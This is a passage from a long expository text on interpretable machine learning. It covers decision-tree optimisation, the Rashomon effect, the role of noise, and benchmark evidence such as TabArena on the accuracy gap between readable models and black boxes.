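Even with these shortcuts, searching more levels remains difficult. Zou and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, each additional level multiplies the work of an exact search by roughly the number of columns times the number of cases, which is 24,000 for the bank. Brita and colleagues' program reaches four levels in reasonable time on medium-sized numerical data, compared with three for an earlier program.

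Later methods give up the guarantee for speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) narrows GOSDT's search using guesses from a black box made of many small trees. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices do most harm near the top of a tree, where they affect the most cases. Their program, SPLIT, compares all combinations of cuts in the top levels, assuming greedy cuts below, then goes back and improves the lower parts. On Washington bicycle hire records, SPLIT was almost as accurate as GOSDT and took about 10 seconds instead of about 1,000.

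An exact search that runs out of time can do worse than a greedy one. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, gave Brita and colleagues' exact program ten minutes to build six-level trees. On a dataset of dry beans, it reached 58.2% accuracy, against 89.7% for a greedy program. The exact program optimizes the left side of a tree before it starts on the right, so an interrupted run leaves a lopsided tree. Kiossou and colleagues reordered the search to start near the greedy tree and move away from it step by step, which raised accuracy to 90.8%.

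Zou and colleagues' method searches widely at the top of the tree, makes greedy guesses below, and then repeats the process further down. It can build eight-level trees from 60 million cases. The results justify the running time in some cases but not in others. On 11 million records of particle collisions, it took nearly 22 hours and scored 0.65 of a point higher than CART, which took under four minutes.

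Searching harder for a tree that fits the training data doesn't always give better predictions either. On 51 small datasets, Zou and colleagues' eight-level trees were more accurate than CART's on the training data (98.6% to 96.7%) but less accurate on new cases (84.1% to 85.2%), because they had learned chance patterns in the sample. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) finds that optimal trees are no more prone to this than greedy ones, but that adjusting their settings to the data is essential.

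### Pixels, sound and words

All these rules use columns that mean something on their own. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a row of three million numbers, and a tree would have to split on conditions such as whether the red value of pixel 412,305 is above 128, which is almost no help in telling whether the picture shows a cat. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, nearly every number changes even though the cat is still in the picture. Similarly, a sound recording may hold 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, and if a speaker starts a hundredth of a second later, each measurement moves 160 places along the row.

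A deep network computes more useful columns from the raw ones. Take a strip of pixels that are either dark (0) or bright (1). A unit with a weight of −1 on one pixel and +1 on its right-hand neighbour gives 1 where dark turns to bright. It gives 0 where the two pixels are equal, and also where bright turns to dark, because the nonlinear step changes −1 to 0. Image networks commonly apply the same few weights at every position, so they detect an edge wherever it falls. Later layers can combine edges into corners and outlines, and those into shapes that distinguish cats from dogs. A short tree might do quite well if it had a column for "pointed ears". But nobody knows how to write a formula for pointed ears in terms of pixels, and the columns that a network computes are not labelled with what they represent.

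Words have meanings of their own, but they also change each other's meaning. In film reviews, "good" and "not bad" are praise, while "bad" and "not good" are complaints. Of these four, the negative ones contain exactly one of the words "not" and "bad", which is the same pattern as the shop's fraud rule. An additive score over single words gets at most three of the four right. A table for every pair of words would fix this example, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the model would still have to work out which word "not" applies to.

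### What better algorithms can fix

The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of the decision-tree algorithm CART, wrote in 2001 that trees deserved an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that he had graded CART, not decision trees in general. A good tree may have existed that CART couldn't find on the computers of the time. She also suspects that the other simple model he had in mind was a plain weighted sum of the variables. This is far more restricted than an additive model, which can use a curve for each variable.

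Rudin is right that a poor search is a fault of the algorithm, and programs can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. But exact search on numerical data is still difficult for trees deeper than about four levels. The other losses in accuracy would remain even with unlimited computing time, because they follow from the form of the model. No tree with 20 leaves can get below 2.5% error on the diagonal, and a sum of separate curves cannot express the fraud rule.

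These limits matter only when the data contain patterns of that kind. With loan files or patient records, an expert who suspects such a pattern can often add a ratio of two columns or a table for a pair of them. This doesn't work for photographs and recordings, because nobody can say which columns to add. Rudin herself accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language.

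## When can a simple model predict as well as a complex one?

People have long disagreed about how often real data contain patterns that a readable model cannot express. The debate goes back to *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), in which Leo Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally needs complex models. Breiman also observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and Rudin thinks this observation defeats his argument.

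Breiman's evidence that complex models predict better came from random forests, a method he had helped to develop. A random forest grows about 100 decision trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and takes a vote among them. On all ten datasets he tried, the forest made fewer mistakes on new cases than a single CART tree. In recognising letters of the alphabet, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow a vote of 100 trees. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better.

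Breiman also observed that different models can predict about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a weighted sum, and many of the resulting formulas use different variables but have errors within 1% of the lowest. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions, all about equally accurate. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

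### Hoadley's scorecard

The journal printed replies to Breiman, including one from Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac and Co., now called FICO. Hoadley had built a large points-based scorecard that used 27 facts about each customer and had 162 weights. He assumed it was missing combinations of facts, but none of the adjustments he tried adding for them improved its results on test data. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Versions of the scorecard with 27 to 36 facts did equally well, which Hoadley recognised as the Rashomon effect.

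He did not claim that this would work on every dataset, and people had put a lot of work into preparing his inputs. In a simplified account of the company's method, he described how engineers turned a year of monthly bills and payments into hundreds of more useful columns, such as how often a customer had been over two months late in the past six months. He suspected that some of the facts in his score stood in for the missing combinations.

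Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception, and that in credit rating accuracy came first and interpretability could be "finessed". He described a money manager who predicted share prices with large neural networks, fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs, and showed the trees to clients. "Keeps them happy!" the manager said. The trees were post-hoc explanations, and Breiman did not mention anyone checking whether they were faithful to the networks.

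Rudin agrees with Hoadley and considers his result typical. She argues that if a dataset has many good models, some of them are likely to be simple. This is not obvious, since all the good models could be complicated. She and her colleagues have tried to prove when it is true.

### Counting the good models

Let *F* be a class of models, such as all trees with up to seven levels. Let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of model *f* on the training data, for example the share of cases it gets wrong, and let *f*\* be the model in the class with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

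*R*(*F*, ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }

where ε is the extra loss that the user will tolerate. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies 21% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proposed the ratio as a gauge of how simple a prediction problem is.

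The simple models in a class are not a random sample of the complex ones, but an example that the researchers call artificial treats them as if they were. If 5% of 100,000 complex models were good, a random sample of 104 would be enough to be 99% sure of including a good one. If only 0.1% were good, it would take 5,156. The additive models in the shop example are all far from the true fraud rule, so drawing more of them wouldn't help.

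### From many good models to a simple one

Their main argument replaces random sampling with distance. Take the distance between two models to be the average difference between the risks they give to the same applicants. Let the loss be the average gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it.
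2. A small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. With the loss used here, two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most δ.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, which means some model together with every model within δ of it.
4. By step 1, that ball contains a simple model. Since the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, the simple model predicts almost as well as the best complex one.
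5. If 50 balls fit inside the set without overlapping, the set contains at least 50 simple models.

Suppose the best complex model has a loss of 0.30, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01. The nearest simple model then has a loss of at most 0.31, so it is in the Rashomon set. Steps 1 and 2 are enough to show this, however few other good models there are. If δ is 0.05, the nearest simple model might have a loss of 0.35, which is above the set's limit of 0.32. A large Rashomon set helps in that case because it may contain a ball of radius 0.05 elsewhere.

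So the argument depends heavily on how well simple models can imitate complex ones. It also doesn't explain why real datasets should have large Rashomon sets, though an extreme case suggests an answer. If a fair coin decided who defaulted, every model would have an expected loss of 0.5, so the Rashomon set would contain all of them, including one that gives every applicant the same risk.

### What noise does

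Noise is the part of an outcome that the inputs don't determine, such as whether a borrower will fall ill next year. Suppose defaults follow a complicated rule that a neural network captures perfectly, while the best small decision tree gets 10% of cases wrong. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, the network is wrong in 30% of cases and the tree in 34% (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), so the network's advantage shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

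With limited data the network may lose those four points too, because it can mistake chance for a pattern. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes the loss more variable from case to case. For a model that is wrong in a share *q* of cases, the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which rises from 0.09 at 10% errors to 0.22 at 34%. Results on the training data then become a worse guide to results on new cases. The researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − *p*, the true error of a near-best model exceeds its training error by no more than

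(2/3*n*) log(*N*/*p*) + √(2σ² log(*N*/*p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of training cases, *N* is the number of near-best models and σ² is the largest variance among them. With the bank's 8,000 loans, a million such models and *p* = 5%, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.22 raises this limit from 2.1 to 3.2 percentage points.

An analyst who sees a model do much worse on new cases will switch to a simpler class. When researchers reversed more and more outcomes in four real datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell. Within a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are good, because each extra level of a tree increases the number of bad trees by a larger factor than the number of good ones. The researchers observed this pattern in 19 datasets and proved it for trees under certain assumptions. With so many good models to choose from, the analyst may then find an even simpler one that does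 as well.

Mathematical proofs cover only parts of this argument, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. When the model class shrinks, the Rashomon set can also make up a larger fraction of it while containing fewer models. A simpler model may still be unreadable. An analyst who cuts a boosted model from 1,000 trees to 300 still has a black box. More data also weakens the pressure to simplify. With eight million loans, the limit of 3.2 points falls to about 0.1, and the network's four-point advantage could reappear.

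### Where the premises fail

The case for simple models is weakest when there is little noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, point out that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function fixes every outcome. A small tree used as a post-hoc explanation of a network will therefore usually lose accuracy, because it has to match the network's noiseless outputs, even though a small tree trained on the real, noisy outcomes might predict them as well as the network does. Some problems without noise are still easy. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, because the different digits are far apart in the data.

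The premise that simple models can imitate complex ones is harder to defend. Rudin and colleagues call it reasonable, partly because trees can approximate any function, but that is true only of trees without a size limit. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite a standard result that *N* constant pieces, such as the leaves of a tree, can approximate a smooth function of *d* inputs with an error of at most a constant times *N*^(−1/*d*). Halving that limit takes 2^*d* times as many leaves, or four times as many for two inputs and 1,024 times as many for ten. Rudin's team also reports that trees with about five levels often match boosted trees on tabular data. This empirical finding is better evidence for the premise, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

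Simple models also need columns that mean something, which photographs and recordings don't supply.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They offer a rule of thumb, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats: if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. The test is easy to run but can mislead. On the shop's payments, CART and an additive model could perform equally only because both had missed the rule and were stuck at 50% accuracy.

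### Recidivism and chairs

In her 2025 paper, Rudin uses the theory to distinguish two kinds of problem. In a non-noisy problem, such as identifying whether a photograph contains a chair, the input determines the answer. In a noisy problem, such as predicting illness or a released prisoner's next arrest, two people with identical records can have different outcomes. She writes that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, "because they can't".

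Her own experience supports this. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and records of cables dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Because the power engineers could read the weighted sum, they could point out faults in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions.

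The division combines two differences, in noise and in the kind of input, that can occur separately. Recognising a chair involves little noise, but it also starts from pixels. Forecasting a patient's illness from a scan starts from pixels too, but it is noisy. Predicting the next word of a text is also noisy, since many sentences can continue in several ways, yet neural networks are far better at it than any readable model. Noise therefore makes a simple model good enough only when the inputs are ones a simple model can use.

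With that condition, benchmarks can test the theory. On tabular data about uncertain outcomes, such as reoffending, loan default or readmission to hospital, the best interpretable model should predict almost as well as the best black box. The gap should be wider where the inputs nearly determine the outcome. The interpretable models tested have to include additive models and well-optimized trees, not only plain weighted sums and CART. If Rudin is right, a rule against using black boxes where interpretable models do as well would cover many of the decisions that concern lawmakers.

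Breiman's own results fit the prediction only in part. On letters, the forest was wrong 3.4% of the time and the single tree made more than three times as many errors. On diabetes, a much less certain outcome, the error rates were 24.2% for the forest and 25.3% for the tree. But on a small dataset about types of glass, both methods made many errors and the forest was still clearly better, at 22.0% against 30.4%. The single trees were built with CART, so a better program might have narrowed the gaps.

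Testing this theory also risks circular reasoning. Nobody can observe noise directly, so if every model is wrong about 28% of borrowers, the cause may be chance or a pattern that all the models have missed. A defender of the theory could explain away any accuracy gap between complex and simple models by saying that the dataset wasn't noisy enough. A fair test has to classify problems by how noisy they are before anyone sees the results. Even some researchers who build interpretable models are less confident than Rudin. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that people still often have to choose between limited performance and a black box.

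### Equal accuracy, different answers

If many models are equally accurate, the bank can't decide which one to use for Dana by comparing their accuracy. Its three-question tree and its points score, for example, give different results for some applicants but might be equally accurate on the 2,000 test loans.

Models that predict about equally well can also rely on different data. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model on loan data from FICO. The four models in the table have AUCs between 0.79 and 0.81. The researchers scrambled one column at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose, which shows how much the model relied on that column.

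| Model | Outside risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine (another black box) | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Columns in a credit file overlap, so models can get similar information from different columns. A borrower who asked what had counted most would probably hear about the outside score from a bank that used boosted trees, and about card balances from a bank that used logistic regression. Both answers could be faithful to the model each bank used. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, found that the importance of a variable can vary substantially between good models of different types, and they question the common practice of interpreting data through a single type of model. Outside lending,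 *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes a study of automated driving in which models with similar performance produced significantly different explanations for the same predictions.

Noise makes disagreement about individuals more likely. Two models that each get 400 of the 2,000 test loans wrong may make the same 400 mistakes, or they may disagree about as many as 800 borrowers. Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove a ceiling on the average disagreement within a Rashomon set:

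2(*L* + ε)(1 − *L* − ε) + 2ε

where *L* is the error of the best model. With ε at 0.01, the ceiling is 13% of cases if the best model is wrong 5% of the time, and 43% if it is wrong 28% of the time. Actual disagreement may be far lower, but in their experiments with small trees it tended to rise as they added noise to most of the 12 datasets. So in the problems where a readable model is most likely to be good enough, the choice among good models may also matter most to the person being judged.

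Retrained networks can differ in the same way, but people expect more from a readable model. Dana can check all three questions in the bank's tree and still not know that she would have gotten the loan under an equally accurate tree.

Rudin and her colleagues see an opportunity in this. Programs can now list all the good small trees for a dataset, and one tool displays 1,365 of them for the COMPAS data. A court or a bank could choose the one that treats groups most equally, or one in which more debt never lowers the predicted risk. The bank could also work out the highest and lowest risk that any good model gives Dana. If even the lowest is above 20%, her refusal doesn't depend on which good model the bank picked. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) develops a related measure of how consistently the models in a Rashomon set classify the same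 person. But listing the whole set is generally intractable, according to the paper, and somebody still has to decide which kind of fairness or consistency should determine the choice.

Breiman preferred to combine the competing models. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which an average of many small logistic regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one. Averaging makes the result depend less on which model the program happens to find. But averaging trees produces a forest, and Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability.

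## How large is the accuracy gap on real data?

The idea that readable models must predict less well owes much of its popularity to a chart that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published in 2016 in a call for research on explainable AI. The chart plotted prediction accuracy against explainability, with neural networks at the accurate but unexplainable end, decision trees at the opposite end, and methods such as random forests in between. Rudin reprinted it in her 2018 paper and pointed out that the axes had no units and the points came from no dataset. She also objected that a comparison on one fixed dataset leaves out the next step, in which analysts read the model, find faults in the data and fix them, as the engineers did with New York's manholes.

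Researchers have measured the gap on real data since the 1990s, and the answer has changed as both kinds of model have improved.

### Pneumonia, arrests and home loans

In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. On one set of records, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. But another program learned readable rules from the same records, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals were sending asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Some of these patients could have died if a model had used the pattern to send them home. The neural network had probably learned the pattern too, perhaps along with others that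 nobody had noticed, so the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients despite its lower accuracy.

Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, an additive model with terms for some pairs of inputs reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for random forests and boosted trees and 0.84 for logistic regression. On a second task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, the additive model and the boosted trees both reached 0.78. Like the network, the additive model had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, but this time doctors could see the asthma term and delete it.

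Logistic regression did far better in 2015 than in the 1990s. The tests differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the original gap came from poor preparation of the logistic regression model. The case also shows that making a model safer can lower its measured accuracy. Deleting the asthma term has this effect because the asthma patients in the test data, like those in the training data, had received intensive care.

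The comparison with COMPAS used a rule list, which is a chain of if-then rules that a person reads from the top. Slides from appliedAI describe how the program CORELS finds one: it collects candidate rules and searches their combinations, discarding those that cannot win. On the Broward County data it produced this list:

1. Male and aged 18 to 20? Predict an arrest within two years.
2. Aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences? Predict an arrest.
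3. More than three earlier offences? Predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly found that a weighted sum of just age and earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

COMPAS may be mediocre, so a model that matches it may still fall short of the best possible black box. Dressel and Farid provided a more useful comparison by also training a flexible black box, a nonlinear support vector machine, on seven facts about each defendant. Its accuracy was no better than 65%.

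The credit case comes from a 2018 contest in which FICO asked teams to train a black box on applications for home-equity credit and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, the two-layer additive model whose AUC was within about 0.02 of the boosted trees'.

Rudin's theory predicts a small gap when the outcome is uncertain and the data columns have plain meanings, as in all three cases. But advocates of interpretable models picked these cases to make a point, so the cases can't show how common such results are.

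### Collections of datasets

In an early comparison across a well-known collection of datasets, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). Whether the remaining gap matters depends on what the model is used for. If predictive power means the improvement over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, and the complex model has an AUC of 0.85, then a simple model with 90% of its predictive power has an AUC of 0.815.

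More recent studies test stronger readable models, especially the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a close relative of gradient-boosted trees, the usual black box for tabular data. Boosting starts by giving every applicant the same predicted risk. The program then fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of its output to the prediction, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. In ordinary boosting, each tree can use several columns, so nobody can separate the effect of each column in the sum. In an EBM, each tree uses only one column, so all the trees for debt add up to a single curve that the bank can plot. The program can then add a limited number of tables for pairs of columns in the same way.

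Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every method, which took 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This claim is modest, because a strict trade-off would mean that every gain in interpretability reduces accuracy, and a single additive model that beats a single black box is enough to refute that. The best black box could still be more accurate than the best additive model.

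*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that tested both types of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets in all. Neither type was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more columns, though their advantage narrowed over time. The review covers papers published up to November 2024, and most of the networks in them were ordinary ones that the bank might use. It doesn't compare additive models with boosted trees.

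The results also varied widely between papers. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, reports that differences between papers accounted for 76–97% of the variation in relative performance. Its conclusion that who ran the comparison mattered more than which model they compared goes a little too far, since papers also differ in their data and subject. Still, a result from a single team is weak evidence. For example, Obster found that the more interpretable methods predicted bicycle traffic in four cities less well, but that is not enough to generalize from.

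The choice of readable model also affects the size of the gap. Billa and colleagues tested their sixteen methods on 216 datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification (choosing between two classes). EBMs came first in regression, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain weighted sums came last. In classification, the EBM had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were too close to rank. A regression study whose only readable model is a plain weighted sum will therefore overstate the gap, while in classification the choice matters less.

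Billa and colleagues also found that the more flexible readable methods, such as EBMs, took ten to a hundred times as long to train as simpler ones. GOSDT took about a hundred times as long as a greedy tree program, and its trees were smaller but very slightly less accurate. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between them and readable models.

### TabArena

The most informative comparison of EBMs with black boxes comes from *TabArena*, an actively maintained public benchmark. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables made from images, data computed from a formula, and tasks that nobody had needed to solve. For most methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. A "tuned" entry uses the settings that did best in validation, and an "ensembled"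 entry averages the predictions from several settings. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try, so a poor setup is unlikely to explain its results.

Tabular foundation models now top the ranking. These are neural networks trained once on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. The bank would feed in its 8,000 old loans with their outcomes, along with Dana's three facts, and the network would estimate her risk without changing any of its weights. One such model, TabPFN-3.5, has 220 million weights, and each prediction also depends on the old loans supplied with it, so the model is even harder to follow than the bank's small network.

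*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a new foundation model from the Chinese company Bairong, reproduces the ranking as of October 2026. The ranking has 99 entries, with different settings of one method counted separately. The table shows six of them. Its last column is an illustration that the next paragraphs explain.

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Improvability | AUC if the EBM has 0.80 |
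|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1957 | 4.4% | 0.83 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | No | 1859 | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | No | 1411 | 17.1% | 0.81 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Mostly | 1254 | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | No | 1173 | 22.7% | 0.79 |
| Linear model, default settings | Yes | 861 | 38.2% | 0.74 |

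Elo is the rating system used in chess. If one method's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected chance of predicting better on a given test is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 400-point Elo lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. LightGBM's lead of 156 points over the EBM means it should win about 71% of the time, and Kumo-Tabular's lead of 703 points means about 98%. But Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that beat all its rivals by 0.001 on every dataset would finish far ahead, even if the difference was barely noticeable in practice.

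Improvability measures the size of the accuracy gap as the share of a method's error that would disappear if the best of the 99 entries replaced it on each test. For two-class tasks, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC. For example, an EBM with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20. If its improvability is 20%, the best method has an error of 0.16 and an AUC of 0.84.

No single method is always the best, and the bank would have to choose one before seeing the results, so it would gain less than the full 20.6% by switching. Even Kumo-Tabular has an improvability of 4.4%. The last column of the table accounts for this by treating the averages as if they came from one dataset. The best error is then 0.20 × (1 − 0.206) = 0.159, and Kumo-Tabular's is 0.159/(1 − 0.044) = 0.166, for an AUC of 0.83. Averages over 51 datasets with different kinds of error don't convert exactly, so these figures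 are approximate. Switching from the EBM to LightGBM would put about one more pair in a hundred in the right order, and switching from the EBM to Kumo-Tabular would do so for about three.

The EBM's entry in the table is "mostly" because TabArena averages the predictions of several EBMs. If the bank averaged their curves instead, it would have a single additive model that it could plot, with nearly the same predictions.

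The gap also depends on the task. The ratings imply that LightGBM beats the EBM nine times out of ten on the 13 regression datasets, but only two times out of three on the 38 classification datasets. Lending, bail and diagnosis mostly involve classification, so the smaller gap is more relevant to them.

### Does the claim of "no gap" survive?

TabArena contradicts DARPA's chart, which put random forests firmly ahead of readable methods. The EBM, a readable model, does slightly better than random forests. The gain in accuracy from a plain linear model to an EBM is also bigger than the gain from an EBM to the best black box, so a bank that still uses a linear model could become much more accurate without giving up readability.

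"No gap" is a fair approximation when the comparison is with tuned boosted trees, especially in classification. When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, boosted trees and conventional neural networks led across the full set of datasets, and the EBM is still only three to six points of improvability behind them in the 2026 ranking. Foundation models have since moved well ahead of all these methods. Rudin published her argument in 2018, when the best competitors were much weaker, and it no longer holds on TabArena's data.

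Foundation models also weaken one reason to expect simple models to keep up, which is the risk that a network will fit random noise. A foundation model doesn't fit its weights to the bank's 8,000 loans. It uses what it has already learned about the patterns tables usually contain, which probably explains why foundation models do best on small tables.

The average may still exaggerate the gap for the decisions that concern lawmakers, because improvability is a relative measure. If one model has an AUC of 0.998 and another 0.999, the first has twice the error, so its improvability is 50%, even though both are almost perfect. In the earlier example of noisy loans, the network was wrong in 30% of cases and the tree in 34%. The noise lowered the tree's improvability from 100% to 12%. A few easy datasets can therefore raise the average a lot. TabArena doesn't sort its datasets by noise, so we can't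 use its overall figures to test Rudin's prediction that the gap is small when outcomes are uncertain.

Some foundation models may also be worse at noisy problems than their average results suggest. Cheng and colleagues trained their model on artificial tables, after removing those whose outcomes were too hard to predict. They warn that this may hurt its performance on real data with weak signals, which they consider common.

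The choice and preparation of the data also matter. TabArena uses each table as it is, without adding columns. A credit analyst would add ratios and counts, as Hoadley's colleagues did. These could narrow the gap, though they might help the black-box models too. Erickson and colleagues say only that such work could change the ranking.

### Later years and new places

TabArena splits each dataset at random, so the test cases come from the same period and places as the training cases. But a bank uses this year's model on next year's applicants, and a court may use a tool built on another county's records. A flexible model can learn quirks of one year or one hospital that improve its accuracy in a random test but don't hold in other years or hospitals.

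*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second benchmark, BeyondArena, to cover these situations. In some of its 142 datasets, all the test cases are later than the training cases. In others, the test cases come from groups that the model has never seen, such as a new hospital or country. The type of split can considerably change how models rank. For two of the grouped datasets, the researchers compared the rankings under a random split and the proper one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was only 0.49 and 0.60.

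The tested foundation models won outright on half of the 142 datasets and tied for first on another fifth. They fell behind on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Their weaker results in tests on later periods were mainly due to the large size of many of those tables. The newsletter Mindful Modeler sets a lower threshold, recommending boosted trees for two-class problems with more than about 44,000 rows.

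Newer models have closed part of this gap. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned neural networks still lead on grouped, later-period and large data, but that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and later-period tables of up to 100,000 rows. For some of the grouped datasets, the company gave its model each case's group label, which the benchmark's procedure does not allow.

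BeyondArena includes no EBM, and its only readable models are linear. In Cheng and colleagues' table of its results, the tuned and ensembled linear model has an improvability of 29.0%, against 17.4% for LightGBM and 7.8% for Kumo-Tabular. On TabArena, the EBM closed most of the gap between linear models and boosted trees. It may do the same on BeyondArena, but we can't tell from these results. Billa and colleagues tested EBMs on data that differed from the training data. In one test, they left the quarter of cases with the highest values out of training and then predicted those cases. The EBM stayed near the top, but only among readable methods.

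### Who runs the tests

Many of the people who run these comparisons also build the models. Prior Labs sells access to versions of TabPFN, and researchers connected with the company helped create both TabArena and BeyondArena. In September 2026 the company announced that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on TabArena, but in the October table it is fourth, behind LimiX-2 and two versions of Kumo-Tabular. The benchmarks' creators declare these interests and publish their code. They also reported that their own foundation models lost on grouped and large data, which makes bias towards such models less likely.

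Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can try many designs on the same 51 datasets and release the one that scores best. Cheng and colleagues' model gained 336 Elo points over its predecessor on TabArena's regression datasets but only 127 on BeyondArena's. The smaller gain may be because BeyondArena is harder, or because the design suits TabArena particularly well. Memorized test data can't fully explain foundation models' lead, though, because this model learned only from artificial tables and its improvability on TabArena is still 11.1%, far better than LightGBM's or the EBM's.

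Supporters of readable models also have interests. Mathias Kraus, a co-author of Kruschel's study, had earlier helped develop IGANN, an additive model made of small neural networks. He and his colleagues found that it could beat the EBM, particularly on small datasets. Billa and colleagues, who found the EBM ahead more often, attributed the difference to a setting in the earlier study that prevented the EBM from using pairs of columns.

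### What a bank or hospital can conclude

Benchmark averages are a poor guide to any particular decision. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) starts from the view that black boxes such as boosted trees predict better than logistic regression, so lenders face a trade-off. But on FICO's home-equity data, logistic regression did almost as well as boosted trees. Both can be true because lenders' data differ in size, noise and how much work went into preparing the variables. Caruana's pneumonia results and the rule list for COMPAS predate current foundation models, so they show only that interpretable models could match the black boxes of their time.

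An organisation can measure the gap on its own records. The bank could train an EBM, boosted trees and a current foundation model on loans made before a certain date, and compare their AUCs on later ones. This need not take much computing time. For each split of the data, Billa and colleagues limited the search for good settings to 100 minutes and the final training to five, on a single processor core. If the bank also wants to lend in a new region, it should run a further test by leaving one of its existing regions out of the training data and testing the models on it. It should also try several readable models, since a weak one would make the gap look larger than it is.

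## Can a deep network be built so that people can read it?

An EBM would be little use for grading knee X-rays, because it would have one curve per pixel. Researchers who want readable models for photographs or text therefore start from a neural network and change its design. Most of their designs leave the early layers opaque but make the last steps use something a person can recognise, such as a picture of a bird's head or the name of a symptom.

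### Birds that look like other birds

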